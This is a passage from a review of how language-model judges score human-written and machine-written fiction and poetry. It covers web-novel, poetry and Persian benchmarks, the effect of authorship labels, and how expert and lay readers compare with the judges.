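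Four language models proposed most of that benchmark's winners, and people then verified them, so a judge that prefers different writing from those models may score unfairly low. This might be why a reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on professional writers' edits scored only 24%.

The quality of the human baseline may also matter, since writers who revise after two rounds of feedback should produce better stories than most people who post on Reddit. But that would not explain why judges favoured imitations of *New Yorker* authors, who were hardly a weaker baseline. Length may explain the difference, because those judges read single paragraphs, while Gemini 1.5 Pro read complete stories, in which it could find plots that led nowhere and scenes that repeated. Judges also seemed to favour machine writing less when they read whole *New Yorker* stories.

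The generator's weakness seems the most likely reason. One reader thought most of the stories were at a seventh-grade level and noticed whole paragraphs repeated. Another complained of "loops or sudden tone discordance". It takes little literary taste to mark down a story that repeats a paragraph, just as earlier judges had no trouble ranking GPT-2's stories below those of Reddit users. The judge and generator were both Gemini models, so any self-preference would have helped the machine-written stories, but it was not strong enough to put most of the systems ahead of the human writers.

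These explanations could be tested on the same 55 prompts. If the judge ranked a stronger generator's stories above the human-written ones but readers did not, the original result would have depended on the AI-written stories being weak. Having Gemini 1.5 Pro score the existing stories one at a time would show how much the pairwise format contributed to the result.

### Web novels as a measuring scale

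In *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025) used stronger generators and a much larger human baseline. They collected 4,000 Chinese web novels, which are published online in instalments. Each novel had more than 10,000 readers. They aimed to rank the novels by a judge's scores and see where a model's writing would fall.

A language model summarised the characters, plot and settings of ten consecutive chapters from each novel. For 100 novels spread evenly across the scale, 24 generators then wrote new chapters from the summaries. DeepSeek-V3 scored the human-written and machine-written chapters from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including literary devices, sensory detail, distinctive dialogue and smooth transitions between scenes.

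The researchers adjusted the eight scores to a common scale and combined them with a statistical method called principal component analysis. It gave the criteria weights between 0.115 and 0.138, so the result is close to a plain average. They then converted each combined score x into a percentile:

percentile of x = (number of novels scoring x or lower) / (total number of novels)

A percentile of 0.90 means a text scored at least as high as 90% of the novels. A generator's final rank is its average percentile.

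Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest, and the best models were close to the maximum percentile. Lin and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached a level "comparable to top-tier works in web novels". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 ranked in the middle, and small models such as Llama-3-8B ranked near the bottom. DeepSeek-V3 therefore did not rank its own writing first, although DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, was among the leaders.

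No human readers rated the machine-written chapters, so we can't compare the judge's results with how readers would rate human and machine writing. The researchers chose popular novels and argue that their benchmark therefore reflects human taste, but the novels' popularity does not show that readers would agree with the judge's scores.

Their main check was to have DeepSeek-V3 score the opening chapters of 25 novels that had won the Mao Dun Literature Prize, a major Chinese award. All scored in the high range. The judge can evidently rate celebrated novels above ordinary web fiction, though its training data may have included these books or praise for them. Like the LitBench pairs, this check uses only human-written texts, so it can't reveal a preference for machine writing.

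Lin and colleagues also had the judge score some classic novels eleven times and found that the results hardly changed. This rules out random variation as a serious problem, but not bias, because a biased judge can make the same error every time.

The generators had an advantage over the novelists because their prompt listed all eight criteria and included a notice that a critic would use them to score the work. Scores on several criteria rise with quantity, such as the number of metaphors or of descriptions of sights, sounds and smells, which a model can supply on request. In one sample, the original passage from a fantasy novel opens with a character warning the hero that his opponent is strong and will be hard to deal with. GPT-4.1's version opens with a sky like an iron curtain scorched by flames, and the judge gave that version 4 out of 5 for literary devices.

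The novelists' chapters were also excerpts from long serials, which put them at the same disadvantage as the *New Yorker* paragraphs. Although the baseline consists of novels, most generators wrote 800 to 1,200 words at a time, less than the average story in Tell Me A Story. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can sustain a plot over hundreds of pages.

The scores on the eight criteria were not independent either. A single factor accounted for 75.6% of their variation, so a chapter that did well on one criterion usually did well on the others. Some of this is to be expected, because good writers tend to be good at several things. But the judge also gave all eight scores in one reply, the format that Tutone and colleagues avoided.

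Lin and colleagues write that the scores confirm an expected order of quality, with classic novels first, web novels second and machine-written text last. That is hard to reconcile with the scores themselves, which put the leading models near the top of the web novels. A blind comparison by human readers of a few hundred of the original chapters with the generated ones could show whether the leading models deserve that position.

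## Poems, and short literary texts in Chinese and Persian

The evidence on poetry is thin. In the main experiment that had a model judge score human-written and machine-written poems side by side, the judge rated the human-written ones higher, as did expert readers. Most other work on poetry judges uses poems from a single source, so it can't show whether judges favor human or machine poems. It does show some mistakes judges make, such as giving good scores to Chinese verse that breaks the rules of its form.

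### Human poets against thirty models

For *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) collected 203 English poems, both famous and little known, from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. The poems date from the 1800s to the present, and each follows one of seven fixed forms, most often the ballad (95 poems) or the sonnet (71). Each of the 30 models was given the form, metre, rhyme pattern and theme of every poem and wrote a new poem from each set, for a total of 6,090.

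Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the poems from 1 to 5 on ten questions, without seeing who wrote them. Seven experts, including professional poets and literature professors, answered the same questions about a sample of 58 poems, 13 of them human-written. The table gives the average scores for overall quality.

| Writer | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human poets | 4.22 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.20 | 2.40 |
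| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.11 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 2.97 | 1.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.13 |

Averaged over these five generators, the judge gap is −1.20 and the reader gap is −1.31, so the judge and the experts put the human poets ahead by almost the same margin. The judge scored every writer higher than the experts did. The experts' averages suggest that only one of them rated each poem, so their scores for any one generator are rough. Their preference for the human poets is still too large to be sampling error. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the reader gap would be about 0.3.

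The judge preferred the human poets most strongly on idiosyncrasy, meaning whether a poem shows its author's personal character. It gave them 3.95 and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models, 2.17. The scores for imagery were much closer, at 4.49 and 4.30.

Gemini may have rated some of the human poems higher because they were famous. It recognised 80 of the 203, either by reciting the original or by identifying the poet's style. But those 80 poems can't explain the whole gap. Even if Gemini gave each of them a 5, the other 123 must have averaged about 3.7 for the overall average to be 4.22, and 3.7 is still half a point above DeepSeek-R1's average. This calculation doesn't account for poems that were in Gemini's training data but that it didn't identify.

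The judge could also usually tell which poems people had written. When asked to rate how likely a poem was to have a human author, it gave the human-written poems an average of 4.28 and poems from each of the main generators an average of 1.86 or less. The experts could generally tell too, so neither set of ratings was blind in practice.

The choice of judge probably matters most. Li and colleagues tried three models in a pilot study and kept Gemini because it agreed with experts most often, 66% of the time, against 55% for DeepSeek-R1 and 44% for GPT-4o. The other two also varied little in their overall quality scores, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.22 compared with 0.63 for Gemini, so they could hardly have produced a gap of more than a point in either direction. GPT-4o is also the judge that strongly preferred imitations of *New Yorker* authors to the originals. Li and colleagues'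 experiment shows that a carefully chosen judge can rank human poets first, but an ordinary leaderboard might not use one.

Even Gemini sometimes scored the AI-written poem higher. Li and colleagues print one pair in which it rated DeepSeek-R1's poem above the human poet's on several questions because it judged the AI-written poem technically flawless.

Two other studies compare human-written and machine-written poems, but on authorship rather than quality. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) uses 1,513 poems by 11 human authors to test whether human and machine poems can be told apart. In *Can AI Write Classical Chinese Poetry like Humans?* (2024), 13 people, most of whom had studied classical Chinese poetry, judged machine-written poems alongside 110 human-written ones.

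### Ranking human poems by where they appeared

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges could tell well-regarded human poems from weak ones. They used 90 poems that other researchers had collected in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, and thirty from magazines that paid $5 to $10 per poem. The last thirty came from a beginners' section of an online forum, where they had received no positive feedback.

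In the 2015 study, lay readers tended to give higher quality ratings to those of these poems that were published in less prestigious places. The correlation between quality ratings and prestige was −0.33, and the highest correlation for any of the nine questions was 0.38, for novelty. In other research, lay readers have even preferred AI poems to those of famous poets.

The models did much better. When they assigned poems to the three groups one at a time, Claude 3 Opus was right for 60% of the poems and GPT-4o for 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. Sawicki and colleagues then gave the models sets of 15 poems, five from each group, to rank from best to worst. They used 100 different sets, so each poem was ranked about 17 times, and they averaged its positions. The average positions for quality correlated with place of publication at 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

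A correlation of 0.87 is easier to picture as a count of misplaced poems. Divide the judge's final list into a top, middle and bottom thirty, and let d be the number of groups by which a poem is misplaced. For three groups of equal size, Spearman's rho simplifies to:

rho = 1 − 0.75 × (average of d² over all poems)

A rho of 0.87 means that the d² values add up to about 16. If no poem was placed more than one group away from its correct group, Claude put 74 of the 90 poems in the right third.

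Part of this success may have come from recognising poems or their authors. The prompt's example of a correct answer lists a poet's name and a title for each poem, so the judges may have been shown names and titles. *Poetry* also publishes much of its work online, so it could have been in the training data. Names and titles are less of a concern in the one-at-a-time test, because its prompt template contains only the poem. The correlations in that test were lower, at 0.57 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

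The judges also seem to have relied on a general impression of quality, whatever they were asked. Claude had to rank poems in one test by how little they resembled others it had seen, and in another by how much they resembled others. It put the poems from *Poetry* first and the forum poems last both times, although following both instructions would have reversed the order.

A judge that works from a general impression could rank human poems correctly and still rate AI poems too highly. In human poems, correct grammar, a consistent tone and controlled imagery tend to accompany other strengths, because poets who have mastered the basics usually have more to say. Suppose a judge responds only to this kind of polish, and a forum poem merits 1 for both polish and originality while a magazine poem merits 4 for both. The judge would rank these two correctly. But it would rank an AI poem that merits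 5 for polish and 1 for originality above both, although an expert might place it near the forum poem.

Sawicki and colleagues included no machine-written poems, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. The explanation fits how OpenAI's o1 ranked prose, since o1 usually placed famous authors above students but models' imitations above the famous authors. It doesn't fit Gemini's scores for the English poems, because Gemini scored the human poets highest even though the models' poems were polished.

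Judges can also agree with people about machine-written poems. In *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, one person rated 30 such poems without knowing which training method had produced them. The ratings correlated at 0.74 with those of a judge from the Qwen family, but one rater and 30 poems are little evidence.

### Tang verse that breaks its own rules

Classical Chinese poetry is a stricter test of a judge because some of its rules can be checked objectively. Chinese syllables carry tones, and poets of the Tang dynasty (618–907) divided these into two classes, level and oblique. In the regulated forms, the second and fourth characters of a line must belong to opposite classes, and in a seven-character line the sixth must match the second. The even-numbered lines must rhyme.

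Wang Zhihuan's line *bái rì yī shān jìn* ("the white sun sinks behind the mountains") has the tone pattern oblique, oblique, level, level, oblique. The next line has the opposite tone class in each position. These classes depend on Tang pronunciation, which makes them harder to check today. For example, *bái* would count as level in modern Mandarin, but it was oblique for Wang.

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models (roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters) write about 15,000 poems in Tang forms. Each prompt specified a form, a poet to imitate, a theme, an emotion and an image, such as a seven-character quatrain in the style of Du Fu about a sad farewell, with willows. All six models then scored the poems from 1 to 5 on prosody (tones, rhyme and rhythm), theme, emotion, imagery and structure,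 and classical language.

The marks were high. Among the four judges whose overall averages the paper lists, Qwen gave the lowest average, 3.86, and Mistral the highest, 4.64. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma received the best marks from the other models, so Ma and colleagues had experts score 50 anonymous poems by each. The judges had rated the three about equally, but the experts gave Qwen 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72.

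Prosody accounts for most of Gemma's deficit. The experts gave Gemma 1.72 for prosody and Qwen 4.46, while Gemma averaged about 4.3 on the other four dimensions. Gemma often wrote seven-character quatrains when the prompt asked for another form, and it sometimes put English words in Chinese lines. The second line of one quatrain reads *jiù mèng rú yān suí fēng* "blown" ("old dreams, like smoke, are blown with the wind"), which puts the English word where the rhyme should be. The tones are also wrong, because the fourth and sixth characters, *yān* and *fēng*, are both level.

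The table shows the rank correlation between the experts' scores and the average of the six judges.

| Dimension | All 150 poems | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Theme | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Imagery and structure | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Classical language | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

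With only 50 poems, the correlation of −0.18 for Gemma's prosody is not distinguishable from zero, though Ma and colleagues treat it as strong evidence that the judges share a blind spot. The experts had also given most of those poems such low marks that the judges had little ranking to match. By contrast, the experts gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.96 for imagery and structure. If they used whole numbers, at least 48 of the 50 poems got a 5, and the correlation depends on one or two poems.

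The scores themselves are better evidence of a blind spot. Six judges rated Gemma's faulty verse about as highly as Qwen's correct verse, so averaging their scores did not remove the error. Adding more judges may therefore not correct a biased one. The prompt may have contributed to the error, because it asked for all five scores at once and left the judge no room to work through the tones.

The experts were not independent of the study. Ma and colleagues call them professional scholars of classical Chinese poetry, but according to an appendix, one is an author of the paper and the other is a project collaborator. Their lack of independence matters less for prosody than for imagery, since anyone who knows the rules can check a rhyme.

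The six judges gave inflated marks to some faulty machine-written verse, but they scored no human-written poems, so the study provides no evidence that they would rate a machine above a Tang poet. The experts' average for the three generators was about 4.0, within the range of the judges' averages, so the inflation wasn't general. To measure a judge gap, researchers could have the same judges score obscure Tang poems, which they would be less likely to recognise than famous ones.

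People can be lenient about form as well. In the experiment with English poems, the judge gave Gemini's poems 4.26 out of 5 for keeping to the required form, and the experts gave them 4.10. A program that checked metre and rhyme gave the same model's poems only 0.50 out of 1 for accuracy.

### One-sentence texts in Persian

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had judges score 200 short literary texts in Persian, 100 written by people and 100 by GPT-3.5. The texts, many of them a single sentence, were about hope, despair, longing, love and friendship. In one generated text, "the world was filled with the color and scent of love" until the beloved left. Human raters gave it an average of 1.2 out of 3 for originality.

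Five graduate students, native speakers of Persian, rated every text from 1 to 3 on six dimensions. Seven language-model judges, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same, following identical instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the students' ratings, averaged over the seven judges.

| Dimension | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts |
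|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Modarres and colleagues don't report average scores by source, so we don't know how much the judges' or the readers' scores differed between human-written and machine-written texts. The correlations show only how accurately the judges ranked texts within each source. Their rankings for creativity and emotion were less accurate for machine-written texts than for human-written ones.

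The researchers did not test why, but the instructions suggest one reason. A rater scores fluency by counting ideas or clauses and elaboration by looking for concrete details, and both tasks are much the same whoever wrote the text. The number of different words in a text, excluding common ones such as "the", correlated at 0.67 with the human elaboration scores. A rater scoring emotion has to distinguish a feeling that comes across strongly from one that seems generic. If GPT-3.5 put hearts and longing into nearly every text, a judge that responds to emotional vocabulary would give them all similar marks, while people would still find some more moving than others.

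Noise in the human ratings could have the same effect. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of people's scores × reliability of judge's scores)

On a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly repeatable scores), the reliability of the five students' average ratings was 0.49 for creativity and 0.42 for emotion. Even a perfect judge would reach correlations of only about 0.70 and 0.64 with those averages. The limit would be lower still for the machine-written texts if the students agreed less about them, perhaps because those texts were more alike. But the students' originality ratings were even less reliable overall, at 0.40, and agreement on originality did not fall.

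The drop could also be due to chance. With 100 texts from each source, the difference between two correlations has a standard error of about 0.14 for a single judge. The drops of 0.14 for creativity and 0.11 for emotion are no larger than that. Averaging over seven judges reduces the error only somewhat, because all seven were compared with the same five students on the same texts.

The judges' scores also depended on how the researchers worded the questions. When the researchers paraphrased the questions on fluency and elaboration, Claude's new scores correlated with its original ones at only 0.33 and 0.36. Showing the judges some scored examples, combining their votes or having them debate their scores did not consistently improve their agreement with people.

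## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the judge was not told which texts people had written. Telling it can change the result completely. Model judges tend to favour whichever text is labelled as human-written, even when the label is false. In the main experiment on this question, labels shifted the model judges' choices about two and a half times as much as they shifted people's.

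### One bus ride in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, first published in French in 1947, tells the same trivial story 99 times. A man argues with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his coat. One version is a sonnet, another is in Cockney dialect, and another avoids the letter "e".

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took thirty of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. GPT-4's versions were on average about as long as Queneau's, so a preference for longer text should not have favoured either source.

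The raters were 556 people from Prolific and 13 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They read a description of a style and two versions of the story, then chose the version that matched the style better. The researchers gave the versions no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels that presented GPT-4's text as human-written and Queneau's as AI-generated. Each person judged five pairs and saw only one of these conditions. GPT-4 was not among the judges, so no judge rated its own writing.

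A second experiment added GPT-4 to the other 13 models, and all 14 wrote their own versions of the thirty styles. Each model then compared every machine-written version with Queneau's. The table shows how often the raters chose the machine-written text.

| Raters | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's versions | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
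| 13 judges, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |
| 14 judges, versions by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | +25.8 points |

All 13 judges in the first experiment shifted towards the human label, and each shifted more than the people did on average. Llama 4 Maverick shifted least and GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted most.

One of the original labels named a famous author and his translator, and the other named a piece of software, so the judges might have been responding to Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shift was about the same size each time.

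The labels always came in pairs. When GPT-4's text had a human label, Queneau's had an AI label, so the experiment can't separate a bonus for the human label from a penalty for the AI label.

### The condition without labels

Only the first column of the table bears on whether judges prefer machine-written text as such. There, the 13 judges chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 52.3%), so on average they had no detectable preference. People chose it slightly more often than the judges did. With 14 generators instead of one, the judges chose the machine-written versions 54.5% of the time, a slight preference.

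These figures are far from the 92.5% of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred a model's imitation of a *New Yorker* author, but the two tests measured different things. Haverals and Martin's raters chose the passage that better matched a style, and a passage can be more convincingly abusive or more telegraphic without being better writing. Queneau's versions are also literary experiments, some of them hard to follow, while GPT-4 mostly produced a straightforward rewrite.

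An average near 50% can also result from strong preferences that cancel out. Without labels, the judges chose GPT-4's science-fiction version in 30 of 38 comparisons, so they must have preferred Queneau's text in some other styles. Different judges' preferences could also cancel out.

Even without labels, the test may not have been fully blind, because *Exercises in Style* is well known and parts of it could have been in the judges' training data. Only 8.3% of the human participants had read it. A judge that recognised Queneau's text would have identified it as human-written, which might have lowered its preference for the machine-written version.

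### How one judge can have both preferences

A judge's choice can depend on the two texts and, separately, on their authorship labels. A judge may therefore prefer AI-written prose when the texts are unlabelled and still favour any text labelled as human-written.

A simple model makes this concrete. Let p be the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the machine-written text. The log odds of that choice are the sum of two parts:

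ln(p / (1 − p)) = T + L

T is the effect of the texts themselves, and it is positive if the judge prefers the machine-written ones. L is the effect of the labels, and it is zero without labels, negative when the labels are correct and positive when they are swapped.

For the 13 judges, the log odds were −0.86 with correct labels and +0.58 with swapped ones. L is half the difference between them, 0.72. T comes from the condition without labels and is −0.02. For people, L is 0.28 and T is 0.21. With these values, the model reproduces all the labelled results in the first experiment to within about 3 percentage points, so treating the two effects as separate is a fair approximation here.

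The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how correct labels would affect a judge that prefers machine-written prose. DeepSeek-R1 chose the imitation over the *New Yorker* author in about 68% of unlabelled comparisons. If correct labels had the average effect, that share would fall to about 51%, and the preference would seem to have vanished. A judge that chose the machine-written text 60% of the time would drop to 42% and appear to prefer human writing. GPT-4o, which had a much stronger preference, would fall only from 92.5% to about 86%. These figures are illustrations, since the effect of labels varied widely between judges and nobody tested it on those paragraphs.

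Haverals and Martin suggest two reasons for the label effect, though they tested neither. Developers train models to treat human judgments as the standard, and AI writing may often appear alongside criticism in the training text. In earlier experiments, people rated the same text lower when they believed a machine wrote it, so a model could have learned this attitude from human writing.

### The same words, praised and faulted

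The judges' explanations for their choices also often changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version relies on phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's mostly adds words such as "bloke" and "geezer". With correct labels, the judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 comparisons, and one praised Wright's spelling as a deep commitment to the accent. When the labels were swapped, they chose it in 35 of 39, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

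The version without the letter "e" has a rule that anyone can check, whereas preferring one kind of dialect writing to another is a matter of taste. Wright's text follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The language-model judges still chose GPT-4's text in 23 of 36 comparisons when it was labelled as human-written, against 11 of 38 when it was labelled correctly. Human judges chose it less often with the false label (6 of 33) than with the correct one (12 of 31). Language models are poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so some may have missed the mistakes and relied on the label.

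In their second experiment, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with the correct author labels and once with the labels swapped. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When it reversed its opinion on a particular point, such as vocabulary or obedience to a rule, the new opinion favoured the text labelled as human in 85 to 97% of cases, depending on the point.

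The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal how they decided. But the explanations do show that a sensible-sounding reason is weak evidence that a judge based its verdict on the text.

### Three fairy tales in the manner of Roald Dahl

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) found a shift in the same direction with longer stories and direct scoring. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, they had ChatGPT write three Italian fairy tales in the style of Roald Dahl.

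Four models then filled in a questionnaire about each story. The prompt attributed the story to a human author, an AI, or a human and an AI together, but the text stayed the same. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label, which gave 3,600 responses. The table shows the average answer to whether the story could win a literary prize, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes).

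| Judge | Human label | Human and AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.73 | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.22 | 3.91 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| Average | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |

All four judges gave the highest score under the human label and the lowest under the AI label. The lower score isn't necessarily a bias, because the judges were asked how other people would receive the story, and a real prize jury might well reject a story by an AI.

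The question about beauty avoids this difficulty, and the labels had a smaller effect on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 5.34 with the human label, 5.25 with the mixed label and 4.92 with the AI label. Much of that difference came from Gemini, whose score fell by 0.93 from the human label to the AI label, while GPT-4o mini's fell by only 0.09. The labels had little effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether the story contained violence.

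Because an AI wrote all three stories, the study can't measure a judge gap. It also had no unlabeled condition, so it doesn't show whether the human label raised the scores or the AI label lowered them. The 100 repetitions make each average precise, but the result still rests on three similar stories.

### Labels that name a model

The effect of an AI label can depend on which AI it names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), tested this with story plans, each a set of 20 one-sentence requirements for events, characters, settings and style. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 scored the plans from 1 to 7. On average, they scored the same plan 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was credited to another language model. Compared with their scores for unlabelled plans, six of the ten judges gave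 both higher scores to plans labelled as their own and lower scores to plans credited to another model. The experiment did not test human labels or finished stories.

The name of the model credited with a text can also sway judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts. The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's standing and "Gemini" to lower it, regardless of which model wrote it. False labels changed preference shares by up to 50 percentage points but ratings on a scale by no more than 12. This difference may partly explain why labels had a larger effect on the forced choices between versions of Queneau's story than on most of the Verona scores.

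The newest judges still respond to labels, at least slightly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score non-fiction from 0 to 10, and changed only the author's name in the filename. On 90 machine-written texts, all three gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 lower when the filename named a language model than when it named a person. On four texts that Popov wrote himself, filenames naming a model lowered the scores from GPT and Gemini but raised Claude's by 0.12 on average. A filename is a much weaker cue than a label above the text, so these small effects don't show that newer judges no longer have the bias that Haverals and Martin found.

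### Why labelled and unlabelled results cannot be pooled

If a researcher combined equal numbers of unlabelled and correctly labelled comparisons from the first Queneau experiment, the judges would appear to choose the machine-written text 39.6% of the time. That would suggest a clear preference for Queneau's writing, although the same judges showed no preference when the texts were unlabelled.

The effect of a label varies, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores would not correct for it. In the second experiment, the shift ranged from −6.7 to +70 percentage points across the combinations of judge and generator. In Popov's test, labels naming a model lowered Claude's score for one document by 0.15 and raised its score for another by 0.23.

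If labels are unavoidable, showing every pair twice, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels, works better. The 13 judges averaged 47.0% across those two conditions, close to their 49.4% without labels. Leaving the labels out is simpler, as long as the researcher also removes authors' names from filenames and other accompanying data.

Judges can also guess who wrote a text, and a confident guess might influence them as a label would. Some of the Gemini judge's preference for the human poems in *POEMetric* could therefore come from favouring human authors, although the experiment did not test this. The judges of the five-sentence stories also usually guessed correctly, but they preferred the machine-written ones. If their guesses influenced them the way labels do, they would have preferred the machine-written stories even more strongly had they judged the prose alone.

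## Whether human readers share the judges' preference

A model judge that rates machine-written fiction above human-written fiction may be making a mistake, or it may be matching the taste of most readers. Earlier results fit either explanation. Lay readers of the five-sentence stories agreed with the judges rather than the two experts, and the volunteers who read Reddit stories scored human and AI writing almost equally. In larger experiments, lay readers have mostly leaned towards AI text. Expert readers preferred human writing until researchers trained a generator on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

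### Two accounts of the same preference

On the first account, the judge is wrong, because some of what makes a story good takes practice to see. Someone who reads one story set in a quaint village may find it charming, while an editor who has read two hundred knows that the writer used the first opening that came to mind. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* could point to the lines where characters explained their own feelings, and several made the same complaint. A lay reader's enjoyment of the story does not refute them, since he may never have looked for the fault. A judge that agrees with him misses the same faults, and a generator trained on its scores will learn to write fiction that pleases people who have read little fiction.

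On the second account, the judge is right and the experts' taste is unusual. Most readers of fiction have no degree in writing, and an expert's criticism of a story is not evidence that they did not enjoy it. Literary training also teaches particular preferences, which change over time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. A panel of experts from 1950 might have faulted different stories. If fiction exists to be enjoyed, a judge that matches most readers' preferences is measuring the right thing.

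The second account only works if lay readers really do share the judges' preference, and share it to a similar degree.

### Imitations of fifty authors

The best evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same excerpts to expert and lay readers. They asked 28 writers, nearly all with an MFA or studying for one, to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with examples in the prompt.

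The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. Each reader saw an unlabelled pair of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The researchers had registered their questions and analysis in advance.

They report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. The ratio compares the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt with the odds that a reader picks the human one. Because readers had to pick one of the two, the second figure is the first turned upside down. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt:

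odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The experts' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. By this formula, p was about 0.27, so the experts chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, nearly three times as often as the AI one. The table converts all the ratios this way, and the shares for the fine-tuned model match the probabilities in the paper.

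| Readers | Generator | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 experts | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| 516 lay readers | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| 28 experts | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| 516 lay readers | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, the experts clearly preferred the quality of the human excerpts, while the lay readers preferred that of the AI excerpts by a small but statistically significant margin. The lay readers' preference for AI excerpts ranged from 50% for one model to 62% for another. They had no detectable preference on style.

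No model judge rated these pairs, but when GPT-4o compared paragraphs from the *New Yorker* with models' imitations, it chose the imitation 92.5% of the time. The lay readers leaned the same way but much less strongly, at 57%, though the comparison is rough because the texts were different.

### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison. This time the experts preferred the AI excerpts, strongly on style and modestly on quality (95% interval about 52% to 63%). The lay readers' preference for AI grew on both questions.

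Chakrabarty and Dhillon's companion paper reports the same reversal with somewhat larger percentages. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62% of cases after they were fine-tuned. The 131 lay readers preferred AI writing in both conditions. Counting one majority verdict per pair, instead of every reader's choice, would move both figures further from 50%, which may explain the larger percentages.

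The experts had firm and similar opinions about which excerpt in a pair was better, and they chose the AI one more often than not. Their agreement on quality, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.41 with the prompted models to 0.67 with the fine-tuned one. This rules out the possibility that the 58% result came from experts choosing almost at random because they could no longer tell good from bad.

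Whether experts prefer human fiction therefore depends on which generator wrote the machine excerpts and how it was used. A judge that always picked the machine-written excerpt would have disagreed with the experts in most of the first set of comparisons and agreed with them in most of the second. Any claim that a judge is biased because it disagrees with experts is likewise limited to particular generators used in a particular way.

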